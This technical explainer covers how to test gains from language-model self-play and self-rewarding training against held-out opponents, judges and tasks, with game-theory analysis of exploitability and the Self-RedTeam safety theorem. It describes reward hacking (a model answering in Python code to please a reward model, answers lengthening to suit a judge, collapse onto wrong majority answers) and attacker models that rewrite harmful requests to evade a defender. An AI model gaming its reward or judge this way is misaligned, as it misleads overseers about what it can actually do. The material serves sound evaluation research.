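# Held-out evaluation of language-model self-play and self-rewarding training gains

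## What self-play and self-reward are, and what a held-out test adds

In self-play, a model trains with or against itself, an earlier copy of itself, or a second model that is also being trained. The method comes from games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later used it to learn the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Researchers have recently applied it to language models. In a closely related method, the self-rewarding loop, a model scores its own answers, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

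Much of the appeal of both methods is that they need little human labelling, but their gains are hard to measure. The opponent or judge that supplies the score changes along with the model, or has weaknesses that the model can learn to exploit, so the score can improve while the model gets no better at anything outside its training. Researchers therefore also test these models with opponents, tasks, judges and people that had no part in the training.

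### How a language model learns from a score

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to then train it to answer questions. Trainers start by showing the model good examples of questions with answers. They then collect comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer, and use these to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable.

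Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. Researchers call π the policy. Training tries to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where r is the reward, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. In mathematics or programming a plain check of the final answer, or a run of unit tests, can take the reward model's place.

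Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the reward model and learns from pairs. Given a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β · log [ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log [ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than π₀ did.

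In either form, the score is only a proxy for what the trainers want, and Lambert treats over-optimizing it as a constant risk. Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the intended task better. For example, in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that their model, trained against one particular reward model, began answering most queries in Python code, even when code didn't help.

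In the standard recipe, the prompts come from a fixed collection and the reward model stays frozen. Self-play and self-reward replace at least one of these with something that changes during training. Here, "training partner" means whatever supplies the challenge or the score in training, whether it is an opponent, an attacker, a task generator or a judge.

### Four arrangements

In safety training, the two sides are an attacker and a defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both. As attacker, the model rewrites a seed request, making a harmful one stealthier or a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer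 was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The attacker is rewarded when the answer is harmful, and the defender when it is harmless. The defender also loses points for refusing a harmless request, so that it can't succeed simply by refusing everything.

WildGuard is the judge here, where "judge" means any model or person that scores answers or picks a winner. An adversarial language game often doesn't need one. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the game Adversarial Taboo for training. One copy of a model knows a secret word and tries to lure a second copy into saying it, while the second copy tries to work out the word and announce it first. A wrong guess loses, running out of turns is a tie, and a simple word check determines who won.

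In a looser kind of game, a task-setter, often called the challenger, writes tasks for a solver. Kuba and colleagues prompt one model to write queries and then to answer them. In the basic version, the challenger's reward is the solver's average score with the sign reversed, so the challenger gets a higher reward for queries that the solver answers badly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a software version in which one model alternates between planting bugs and fixing them.

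In debate, a form of self-play, two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question before a judge that has less information than they do. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters can read a short story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Each debater gives an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, assigns a confidence to each side, and each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side. One debater is always defending a wrong answer, so skill at debating can help either the right or the wrong answer win. Arnesen and colleagues therefore measure how often a debater wins separately from how often the judge reaches the right answer.

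Self-scoring needs no opponent at all. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the loop that later work builds on:

1. The current model writes four different answers to a new prompt.
2. The same model, prompted to act as a judge, scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does so three times and the scores are averages.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
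4. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which then writes and scores the next batch.

With a frozen reward model, the quality of the judging stays fixed throughout training. In this loop, the judging can improve along with the answering, as the authors hoped, but it can also get worse.

### Why the training curve misleads

When a model plays a copy of itself in a game with a winner and a loser, each copy wins 50% of the time, however well the model plays, provided the copies take each side equally often and ties count as half a win. This is because the two copies have the same chance of winning and those chances add up to one. Similarly, in games scored by points where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average score in self-play is always zero. For this reason, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, left self-play scores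 out of their strictly competitive results and matched the model against GPT-4 instead.

A model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself is weak evidence that it is improving. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on simple two-player games and recorded win rates of 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% at steps 16, 128 and 384, each against the version from 16 steps before. They take the steady rate as a sign that the opponent got harder as the model improved. That may well be right, since their trained models also did better on outside reasoning tests. But a model that had stopped learning would have much the same win rates, so the evidence of improvement has to come from the outside tests.

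During safety training, the attack success rate usually changes. This is the share of attack attempts that make the defending model do what it should refuse or ignore, so lower is better for the defender. When the rate falls during self-play, the defender may have become harder to fool, or the attacker may have become worse at fooling it. If one set of weights plays both roles, every update meant for the defender also changes the attacker.

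Image recognition offers an old precedent. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot, 2017) studied classifiers trained on slightly altered images, using a quick computation on the classifier itself to choose the alterations. The classifiers learned to make that computation produce weak attacks rather than to withstand strong ones. Alterations computed on other, undefended models still fooled them.

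A self-awarded score is open to the same doubt. The training curve plots the average of the model's own reward r(x, y), but the trainers care about the average of some outside reward o(x, y) for the same answers, which can stay flat while the first rises. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* and found that wrong scores did far more lasting damage with a judge that kept changing with the model than with a frozen one. But freezing the judge does not remove the problem. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger and a solver train under a frozen judge, and without a length control the solver's answers keep getting longer because the judge tends to favour long ones.

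### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose three teams each run attacker-and-defender self-play, and all three see the attack success rate fall from 60% to 20%. Each team keeps the old and new versions of both players, tests every pairing, and then adds one attacker that had no part in training. The figures below are invented. They give the attack success rate in percent, with the two pairings from the training curve in bold.

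| Attacker | Run 1: old defender | Run 1: new defender | Run 2: old defender | Run 2: new defender | Run 3: old defender | Run 3: new defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | **60** | 10 | **60** | 55 | **60** | 10 |
| New attacker | 75 | **20** | 25 | **20** | 75 | **20** |
| Outside attacker | 50 | 15 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 48 |

Run 1 shows real progress. The new attacker is stronger than the old one, since it beats the old defender 75% of the time instead of 60%, but it beats the new defender only 20% of the time. The outside attacker's win rate also drops, from 50% against the old defender to 15% against the new one.

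In run 2, the change in the attacker accounts for 35 of the 40 points of the fall, since the new attacker succeeds only 25% of the time against the old defender. Changing the defender as well accounts for the other 5 points. The outside attacker does about as well as before.

The first two rows of run 3 are identical to those of run 1, so they can't distinguish the two runs. In run 3, the defender learned to stop its own attackers, old and new, but what it learned does not carry over to an attacker it did not train against. Runs 2 and 3 both show partner-relative gain, an improvement that appears against the training partner and shrinks or vanishes against held-out ones.

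The pairings off the training curve are a small example of cross-play, which pairs models or checkpoints that did not train together and compares their results with those against their own training partners. Cross-play among a run's own checkpoints takes little compute and is enough to expose the problem in run 2, but exposing the problem in run 3 requires the outside attacker.

In a real table with 200 attempts per cell, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 50% is about 5 points, so neither 47 nor 48 is distinguishable from 50. A defender that refuses every request would score zero in every row, so the table also needs to show how often the defender answers harmless requests. The rates being compared must also allow the same number of tries per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published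 rates count a harmful goal as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of counting as a success after 392 tries.

The judge that decides which attacks succeeded can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, purely because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on the two. An old and a new defender may differ in just this way if training has changed how the model words its answers.

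### What testers can hold out

Held-out means kept out of training, and also out of the choice of settings and checkpoints. Testers can hold out several things:

| Held out | The test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Play against models from other training runs or other developers | Whether the skill extends beyond one partner's habits |
| Attack method | Attack with a technique absent from training | Whether the defender resists harmful requests in general or only one attacker's style |
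| Task source | Set problems written by people or by a different generator | Whether the solver improved at the subject or only at its own kind of question |
| Judge model | Have a different model rescore the answers | Whether higher scores depended on the training judge's tastes |
| Ground truth | Compare answers with a result known independently of any judge | Whether answers that persuade or score well are also correct |
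| People | Let people play, attack or grade | Whether the model copes with partners unlike itself, and whether model judges share a blind spot |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A judge from a different developer may still favor long answers as much as the training judge did, and only ground truth or careful human graders would reveal that. But many tasks have no ground truth, and human testing is expensive. Liao and colleagues tested only every second checkpoint with human players because of the cost. An outside opponent also has to be strong, since beating a weak one proves little. The most demanding opponent is one trained specifically to beat the frozen model, which gives an estimate of the model's exploitability, roughly how much a well-prepared adversary could gain against it.

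Held-out is a stricter condition than unseen. Fresh samples from the training generator are unseen, but they share its vocabulary, common topics and gaps. Self-RedTeam trained on plain requests from a collection called WildJailbreak, and its tests include adversarial requests from the same collection, other benchmarks and automated attack programs. The WildJailbreak test requests are new to the model, but the attack programs are also a new source, so a good result against them is stronger evidence that the training gains generalise.

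A judge or test is held out only if it was not used to choose settings or checkpoints, a condition that is easy to overlook. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 for the final comparisons. Claude 2 never supplied a reward, but its preferences helped determine the finished model, so only GPT-4 counts as a held-out judge. Kuba and colleagues report that higher rewards from their first reward model did not bring higher scores on AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following, and that a second reward model proved more reliable. AlpacaEval therefore influenced their choice of reward model, and they also report their main results on it.

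## What theory guarantees about self-play and self-reward, and what it leaves untested

Held-out tests cover only the opponents and tasks that somebody thought to try, so a proof that training must produce a good model would be useful. Game theory offers such a proof for an attacker and a defender, and there are newer results for self-reward. Most of these results describe where training would end if it ran perfectly. How close real runs come to that point is mostly unmeasured.

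### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Write v(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, so that player 2's is −v(π₁, π₂). A pair (π₁*, π₂*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone:

v(π₁, π₂*) ≤ v(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ v(π₁*, π₂) for all π₁ and π₂

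Every equilibrium of such a game has the same payoff, v*, the value of the game. The best response to π₁ is the opposing policy that holds player 1 to the lowest payoff, and the exploitability of π₁ is the amount lost to it:

exploitability(π₁) = v* − min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂)

A player's exploitability is the most that any opponent can push its expected payoff below the value of the game, and it is zero when no opponent can do so. For a pair of policies, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this loss over the two player positions.

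Ordinary match results can be a poor guide to how much an agent would lose to its strongest possible opponent. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent on Leduc, a toy version of poker, and played it against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 units a game. A best response to the agent would have won 2.39 units a game, slightly more than the 2.37 that a best response to a player choosing moves at random would win.

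### Beating every predecessor while getting no better

In rock-paper-scissors, a model can beat its previous version at every step yet make no overall progress. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose training starts from a policy that always plays rock, and each round replaces the current policy with a best response to it.

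| Checkpoint | Policy | Score against previous checkpoint | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always rock | – | 1 |
| 1 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Always scissors | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Always rock | 1 | 1 |

Each checkpoint wins every game against the previous one, but exploitability stays at 1, the maximum for this game, and after three rounds the model returns to its initial strategy.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each policy a has a rating f(a) and the result of a match between a and b is the difference, f(a) − f(b). In a cyclic game, each policy's wins and losses average out to zero over all possible opponents. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. Self-play relies on the transitive part, where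 beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a looser definition, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, but rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet either definition.

Comparing each checkpoint only with an earlier one nearby can make a cycle look like steady progress. In a softer version of the example, each policy plays its favourite move about 71% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all three. Each checkpoint then beats its predecessor 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, treats 75% as odds of 3 to 1 and multiplies the odds across successive checkpoints. If only neighbours play each other, Elo gives checkpoint 3 odds of 27 to 1 over checkpoint 0, a predicted win rate of 96%. The two are the same policy, so the real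 win rate is 50%. The SPIRAL win rates are this kind of comparison, because they are measured against the version from 16 steps earlier.

Playing every checkpoint against every other would expose the loop here, but only because the table includes all three moves. If training had stopped at checkpoint 1, the table would have held only rock and paper, and paper would have looked like progress. Balduzzi and colleagues show more generally that, without further assumptions about the game, testing a finite set of players cannot rule out a cycle that runs through a player nobody has tried.

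How much this matters depends on the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) sorts strategies into ranked clusters. A cluster's rank measures transitive skill, and its size measures how much cycling there is at that level. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play can be proved to reach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess. When information is hidden or payoffs don't sum to zero, self-play can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Many language games have hidden information, such as the secret word in Adversarial Taboo.

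### The Self-RedTeam theorem

The best-known guarantee for safety self-play describes the equilibrium and does not address whether training converges to it. Liu and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, consider an attacker that sends a prompt and a defender that answers it. A reward model scores the exchange, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but not very useful. They prove in Theorem 1 that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0, and so counts as safe.

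The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some prompt y₀ draws an unsafe answer from the equilibrium defender.
2. The attacker could send y₀ every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the defender's average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and average at least 0. It would gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

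The conclusion covers prompts that the attacker never actually sends, which is what makes it attractive.

Real training stops short of equilibrium. Suppose each side could still gain up to ε by changing strategy, and let V be the defender's average score. The defender would score at least 0 by refusing everything, so V is at least −ε. The attacker would gain at most ε by sending any one prompt y every time, so the defender's average score on y is at least V − ε, and therefore at least −2ε.

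If the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, as the published proof assumes, nothing is lost for any ε below ½. The score on each prompt is either −1 or at least 0, and −1 is ruled out. But language models sample their answers. Let p be the chance of an unsafe answer to some prompt and h the average score of the safe answers to it. Then

−p + (1 − p) · h ≥ −2ε, which gives p ≤ (h + 2ε) / (1 + h)

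Where safe answers score 0, an ε of 0.01 allows unsafe answers up to 2% of the time, enough for an 87% chance of at least one in 100 tries. Where safe answers score 1, the bound is 51%, and even an exact equilibrium allows 50%. For example, an attacker might always send a prompt to which no answer scores better than a refusal, and the defender might always refuse it. On some other prompt, the defender might give an excellent answer half the time and a dangerous one the other half, for an average score of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender gains nothing by fixing its answers there because the prompt never comes up.

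### What the theorem needs from a training run

The reward that Liu and colleagues trained on differs from the one in the theorem. It has an amount a for whether the answer is harmless and an amount b for whether the model was right to answer or refuse. The defender's score is:

| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | −a − b | a − b | a + b |
| Harmless request | b − a | a + b | a − b |

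When a equals b, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores 0, the same as a refusal, so a score of 0 no longer implies safety. A different and stronger argument is still possible from the table. A perfect defender earns a + b on every prompt. If the defender could switch to that policy, the same two steps put its average score on any prompt at a + b − 2ε or more. A harmful answer scores at least 2a less than the best one, so p is at most ε/a, and at an exact equilibrium it is zero even for sampled answers. This argument requires a defender that always agrees with the classifier about which requests are harmful, which is a stronger assumption than the original proof's defender that refuses everything.

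Both arguments require ε to be small, but training does not measure it. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues write that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. They cite the defender's win rate for harmlessness, which settles near 100%, and its benchmark results as signs that training is moving in the right direction. The win rate estimates V, the score against the current attacker. It does not measure how much a different attacker could gain, which is how runs 1 and 3 differ in the earlier worked example. The benchmarks are better evidence and belong in the discussion of the experiments.

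The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites seed requests, and it is rewarded for keeping their harmful or harmless intent and penalized for drifting from the starting model. The theorem allows garbled strings like those an automated search program produces, but this attacker would probably never find them. It also writes only half of the defender's training prompts, and the rest are left unaltered. Finally, equilibrium is defined by what happens when one side changes its policy alone, which neither side can do here because one network plays both.

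The rewards no longer sum to zero once the extra terms are included, because both players earn points for correct formatting and only the attacker earns a bonus for keeping the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues treat the extra terms as rules about which policies are allowed, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. As written, it doesn't seem to, because their rules forbid a defender to refuse harmless requests and require an attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts, which excludes both of the switches in the proof.

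The argument can be repaired if a share q of the attacker's prompts is harmful and y₀ is a harmful prompt. If the defender refuses only the harmful prompts, and the attacker replaces only its harmful prompts with y₀, the contradiction returns, but the slack grows from 2ε to 2ε/q, or 4ε when half the prompts are harmful. Even then, actual training replaces the rules with fixed-size bonuses, which match the rules exactly only as the penalties grow to infinity.

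In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model misses some kind of harmful answer, a defender can give that kind of answer to every prompt and still be at equilibrium. More self-play won't reveal the problem, because the same reward model determines the winner.

### What the self-reward theorems guarantee

For self-rewarding loops, the theory asks where repeated self-scoring leads. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model:

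rₜ(x, y) = log πₜ(y|x)

Using log-probability as the reward is quite different from the loop of Yuan and colleagues, where the model reads an answer and scores it. With the log-probability reward, the ideal update raises every answer's probability to some power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so likely answers become more likely.

Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if, after T rounds, the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of failures is at most

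(1 / γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The bound depends on the starting model through κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability that model gives its top answer. The κ₀ term shrinks exponentially with T, so the authors conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start. For a single round, by contrast, they prove that the failure share in the worst case is at least of order √(κ₀/n), leaving out a factor for the size of the model class.

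The definitions weaken that conclusion because c is a minimum that includes round 0, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so any number of rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very loose for long answers. If a model gives each token of its top answer a probability of 90%, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, n would have to exceed a billion before the bound dropped below 100%.

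A more basic limit is that the top answer is the model's own, and the theorem does not require it to be correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not train the model toward any outside preference.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reach the same end point and call it model collapse. They analyse majority-vote rewards, where the model samples several answers to a question and each answer gets 1 if it matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise. Their Proposition 1 is that training drives the probability of the model's initial top answer towards 1, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. A model that answered "0" to every maths problem would get the full reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the mechanism for a wide range of self-generated rewards as sharpening, meaning that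 training amplifies what the model already favours. This helps when the model's confidence tracks correctness, but otherwise it entrenches mistakes.

### A right answer at 30% and a wrong one at 50%

Take a question on which the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and four other wrong answers 5% each. *PowerFlow* (2026) gives a formula for how a majority-vote reward moves the odds when every update is exact. If R(y) is the expected reward for answer y in the current round and β the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, then

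log-odds of top answer over y, next round = log-odds now + (R(top) − R(y)) / β

With a very large number of votes, the wrong answer wins every time, so R is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. With β set to 1, each round multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 2.7. The right-hand columns of the table show the log-probability reward for comparison, with an update strength that squares each probability before rescaling.

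| Round | Majority vote: correct | Majority vote: wrong leader | Log-probability: correct | Log-probability: wrong leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 73% | 26% | 71% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% | 11% | 88% |
| 3 | 3% | 95% | 2% | 98% |

This is a success by Fu and colleagues' criterion, because the model has become nearly certain of its top answer. Its reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy on the question fell from 30% to 2 or 3%.

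If training penalizes distance from the original model instead of the previous round's model, the wrong answer's probability does not converge to 1. Its odds can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the choice of penalty hardly matters.

A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. In the example above, the majority vote fails because one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the case with two possible answers, which is the only case where the majority is wrong exactly when the chance of a correct answer is below one half.

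The usual training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes recovery harder as training goes on. It scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually in standard deviations. *TRUER* (2026) gives the example of 32 samples in which 18 share a wrong answer and 10 are correct. The 18 each score 0.88, while the 10 correct answers and the other 4 each score −1.13. Once the majority reaches 95%, each majority answer scores only 0.23, but any remaining correct answer scores −4.36. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to this growing penalty on minority answers.

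Actual votes use small groups, and chance can help the correct answer. In the 30%-to-50% case it comes out ahead of the wrong one in about 26% of votes among 8 samples, 10% among 32 and 3% among 64, if ties are split evenly. A few lucky votes early on could in principle put it in the lead for good. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out the chance of this. When each answer's score can move independently and the steps are small, the runner-up wins with probability

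1 − Φ( gap / (σ√η) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, gap is the starting difference in log-probability, η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. In their illustration, with two nearly level leaders, groups of 8 and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of runs.

But "nearly level" here means very close. With only two answers and groups of 8, σ is about 0.49, and the correct answer has a 30% chance only if the starting shares are roughly 51 to 49. If the shares start at 50 to 30, the gap is more than seven standard deviations, so the correct answer has practically no chance.

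In a real network, an update to one answer also moves the others because they share weights. Hwang and colleagues found that a formula ignoring this fits small language models only if they inflate the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. Once they measured the coupling between answers, they could forecast before training which answer each multiple-choice question would settle on. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 cases had an answer that reached 95%, and no other answer later overtook it in any of them.

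The analysis so far treats each question more or less on its own. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a single question is the wrong unit of analysis for ordinary training, where each update uses hundreds of different questions. They estimate that a question's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other questions, whose errors mostly point in unrelated directions and cancel. Across five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error.

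They also followed 66 hard problems that were outside the training set and had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues' proposition rules out such corrections because it considers one question in isolation. The 30% answer may therefore survive if what the model learns from other questions carries over. Training on other questions can also displace a correct answer that was initially the most common. When Hwang and colleagues trained on questions in sets of 64, the initially most common answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone.

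Wilson and colleagues don't claim that votes work as well as true answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true answers raised it to 84.5%. Errors also cancel only when they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of a set of correct labels, either at random or by a rule based on response length. The random errors left the direction of the update intact, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 to the true direction. The length rule reduced the cosine to 0.29, and when it reversed 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. A self-judging model that favours long answers makes this second kind of error on every prompt, so the result gives little reassurance about training on its judgments.

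### Why nobody can compute exploitability for free text

Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, which means working through every position in the game. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Text prompts are far more numerous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. For each prompt, a tester would need the defender's average score over its sampled answers.

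Testers can freeze the policy and train an opponent to exploit it. On average, this exploiter can't win more than the best response would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in games where they knew the true exploitability. Their neural-network exploiter found 86% of it against a random player in Leduc poker. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, it found 98.9% against random play but only 69% against a policy that always calls. In that game, an older search method built on poker-specific rules found 65% against random play and 99% against the policy that always calls. Either method alone would have understated the exploitability of one very bad player by about a third.

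Exploitability is also a coarse measure. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. That may suit language models better, since how hard it is to find a prompt that defeats a model is more informative than whether such a prompt exists.

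In free text there is no true figure to check against, so when an exploiter wins nothing, we can't tell whether the defender is sound or the exploiter searched badly. Random testing does give an upper bound, but only on the average failure rate across a collection of prompts. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection all get safe answers, the failure rate on that collection is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The failure rate on the worst possible prompt could still be 100%, and the ε in the safety theorem has to cover that prompt.

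## Language games played against opponents outside training

A game's rules determine the winner, so testers can check a self-play gain without a judge by changing the opponent. The trained model can play a fixed panel of outside opponents, partners from separate training runs, or a new opponent trained specifically to beat it. Tests of language models rely mainly on fixed panels, which take the fewest resources but are the least rigorous of the three.

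Even a very weak outside opponent can reveal a failure that doesn't appear in the training curve. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two small neural networks (not language models) trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 training games, one of them won 73.5% of the time against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6% of the time, although its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout.

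### Playing a fixed panel

A panel test has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained model, and keep the version from before self-play for comparison.
2. Choose opponents that supplied no training games and had no influence on settings or checkpoints.
3. Play both versions against every opponent, switching seats halfway, because many games favour the first player.
4. Count wins, draws, losses and rule violations separately.
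5. Compare the two versions opponent by opponent before averaging.

A fixed opponent plays the same way from the first game to the last. GPT-4 counts as fixed because, although it responds to each move, it learns nothing from one game to the next. An adaptive opponent would change its strategy after losing.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) studies game strategies that language models write as programs. Each method plays five opponents from training and five held-out ones, and the gap between the two scores estimates the partner-relative gain. This estimate is fair only if the two groups are equally hard to beat, which could be checked by scoring an untrained version against both.

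Step 4 matters more in language games than in chess because language models often break the rules. Excluding games with violations may overstate the skill of a model that follows the rules with its training partner but breaks them when confused by an unfamiliar opponent's phrasing. *EpiAgent* (2026) tests bargaining and poker agents against five opponents and labels its average over violation-free games "valid reward", so readers can see that it excludes games with violations.

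### SPAG and the problem of a familiar opponent

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues ran an early test of self-play-trained models with GPT-4 as the only opponent. Their method, SPAG, trains models on Adversarial Taboo, a secret-word game. The models first learned the game by imitating GPT-4's games against itself on 30,000 target words, then went through three rounds of self-play. In the test, they played GPT-4 on 168 everyday words, once in each role, and their win rate rose after every round of self-play.

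GPT-4 was a fixed opponent but not really outside training, because each model's self-play partner was a copy of itself that had learned to play like GPT-4. Some of the gain may therefore be skill against GPT-4's style in particular. The test words were probably familiar too, since self-play drew its targets from the 50,000 most frequent English words.

Cheng and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different rounds. Later defenders did better against the attackers, which makes it less likely that the result came from attackers getting weaker. However, all of those attackers came from the same run.

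### SCO-PAL's four opponents

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) presents SCO-PAL, a method in which a 7-billion-parameter model plays itself 1,000 times at each of six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Kuhn poker (a three-card version). The method scores each move in a given position by the share of games won after it was played there. The model then learns to imitate moves that won more than half the time and to prefer them over the others.

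The four test opponents were all fixed: a random player, GPT-3.5, an April 2024 version of GPT-4, and Monte Carlo tree search, which picks moves by simulating many continuations. Each match-up had 100 games, and draws counted as half a win.

| Opponent | Before training | After SCO-PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| Tree search | 5.8% | 10.6% |
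| Average | 32.2% | 50.1% |

The abstract reports an improvement of about 30% over baselines. The gain is 18 percentage points (56% in relative terms) over the untrained model, and 7 and 8 points over two other training methods, one of them SPAG. The 30% figure is closest to the relative gain over the average of all three baselines, which is 28%.

The gain against tree search is the least convincing. About five-sixths of it comes from Kuhn poker, where the model's win rate rose from 21% to 45%. In the other five games, the average win rate rose from 3% to about 4%. Win rates are also hardest to interpret in Kuhn poker, because they don't account for the size of the bets. Against the random player, the model's Kuhn poker win rate fell from 39% to 35% after training.

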